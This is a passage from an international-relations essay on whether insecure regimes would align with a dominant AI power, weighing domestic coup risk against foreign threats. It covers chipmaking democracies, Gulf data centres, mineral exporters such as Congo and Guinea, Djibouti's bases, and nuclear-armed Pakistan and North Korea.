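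This makes it difficult to tell omnibalancing from bandwagoning by counting the states that align. The order in which they align and what they ask for would be better evidence. If David is right, the rulers in most danger at home should align first and ask for guards, intelligence on plots and no criticism of their prisons. If rulers align because they fear the dominant power itself, the countries it can most easily hurt should align first and ask for guarantees that it won't harm them.

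The risk from a patron may also change over time. Suppose that the foreign risk from alignment is 5% a year for three years and then jumps to 30%, because the power no longer needs what the ruler supplies. Suppose too that he cannot leave, because his police and guards depend on its systems. If resisting carries a 1% foreign risk throughout, these are his chances of still being in office:

| After | If he aligns | If he resists |
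|---|---|---|
| Three years | 62.5% | 49.7% |
| Four years | 39.4% | 39.3% |
| Five years | 24.8% | 31.2% |

Aligning with the dominant AI power benefits a ruler over three years but leaves him worse off over five. A ruler who expects a coup this winter may still sensibly align, because the later harm won't matter to him unless he survives the winter. His country will probably outlast him, though, and could remain dependent on that power under his successor.

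### Would their choice matter?

Most insecure regimes would add little to a coalition against a dominant AI power, because they control few of the things that power needs, the most important of which is the ability to make advanced chips. American Compass' *Protecting American AI Dominance from China’s Globalization Playbook* notes that Japanese, Dutch, Taiwanese, German and South Korean firms share with American firms a decisive advantage in the machinery and factories that produce these chips. Davidson singles out ASML, the Dutch company whose machines are essential for making them, and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC.

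These are all democracies, whose leaders can usually give up power without fearing for their lives. South Korea has imprisoned several former presidents, but after trials rather than coups. Omnibalancing is therefore of little use in predicting how these governments would act. They should respond mainly to foreign threats, as Walt expects.

Foreign threats may keep Taiwan, Japan and South Korea on the American side. Davidson's plan for a coalition to bargain with the United States depends on a believable threat to turn to China if the United States withholds its best AI. Taiwan could hardly make that threat, because China claims the island as its own territory. Japan and South Korea rely on American forces for protection. The Netherlands has more freedom, but the United States could punish one country's defection more easily than a joint one. The coalition could easily fail even if no insecure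 regime changed sides.

Insecure regimes would matter more if they held something other countries needed, because a dominant power could buy off a ruler for much less than his country's cooperation was worth. Suppose several mineral exporters agreed to sell only to powers that shared their best AI. The dominant power could break the agreement by offering one president better bodyguards and warnings of plots. The president would be safer, but his citizens would lose the access to AI that the group might have won for them.

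Insecure regimes could also support a dominant AI power at the United Nations. Each of the 193 member states has one vote in the General Assembly, however weak it is, so a group of client governments could help defeat a resolution calling for limits on military AI. This would give the dominant power diplomatic cover but have limited effect on the balance of power, because General Assembly resolutions on such matters do not bind states.

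### Insecure regimes with something to offer

The Gulf monarchies have the money and energy to build large data centres, and Segal counts them among the "middle AI powers". They already lean towards the United States, so they might mainly strengthen its lead. But hosting American data centres would also give them leverage over it. Davidson suggests that allies could demand "kill switches" that would let them disable American data centres if Washington cut off their access to AI. He also mentions putting the data centres where others could easily attack them. The planned campus in Abu Dhabi will be in such a place, because the Emirates could cut its power and Iran could fire missiles at it. The more the Americans depend on the campus, the more they will have to care about who rules there, so they might protect the ruling family more firmly or insist on more influence over it.

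Some poor countries have minerals that are hard to replace. The Democratic Republic of Congo mines most of the world's cobalt, which is used in batteries. In early 2025 its government offered the United States access to minerals while seeking help against the M23 rebels, who had captured the largest cities in the east. This is close to the bargain David described, although the threat was partly foreign because Rwanda was backing the rebels. Guinea has the world's largest reserves of bauxite, the ore from which aluminium is made, and supplies most of China's imports of it, so its rulers can offer China more than payment for cameras. But access to a mine, like access to a base, gives a foreign power a reason to protect a ruler only if his successor might end that access.

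Djibouti, on the Red Sea, hosts American and Chinese bases a few miles apart. Both countries pay rent to the government of President Ismaïl Omar Guelleh, who has ruled since 1999. If one power became dominant, it might demand that he expel the other. He would lose the expelled country's rent and the freedom to play the two against each other, so he might be slower to choose a side than a ruler who hosts only one power.

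Trying to remove a ruler who controls nuclear weapons is much riskier for a foreign state, so such a ruler has less reason to align out of fear. In Pakistan, the generals control the weapons and have repeatedly seized power. A civilian prime minister there might welcome foreign protection against the generals, but he could not deliver the nuclear arsenal in return. In North Korea, Kim Jong Un controls both the army and the weapons. He could probably refuse an offer from a dominant AI power unless its AI became good enough to find and destroy his missiles before he could fire them. He would then face a much greater foreign threat if he resisted, and might align even if he had no serious rivals at home.
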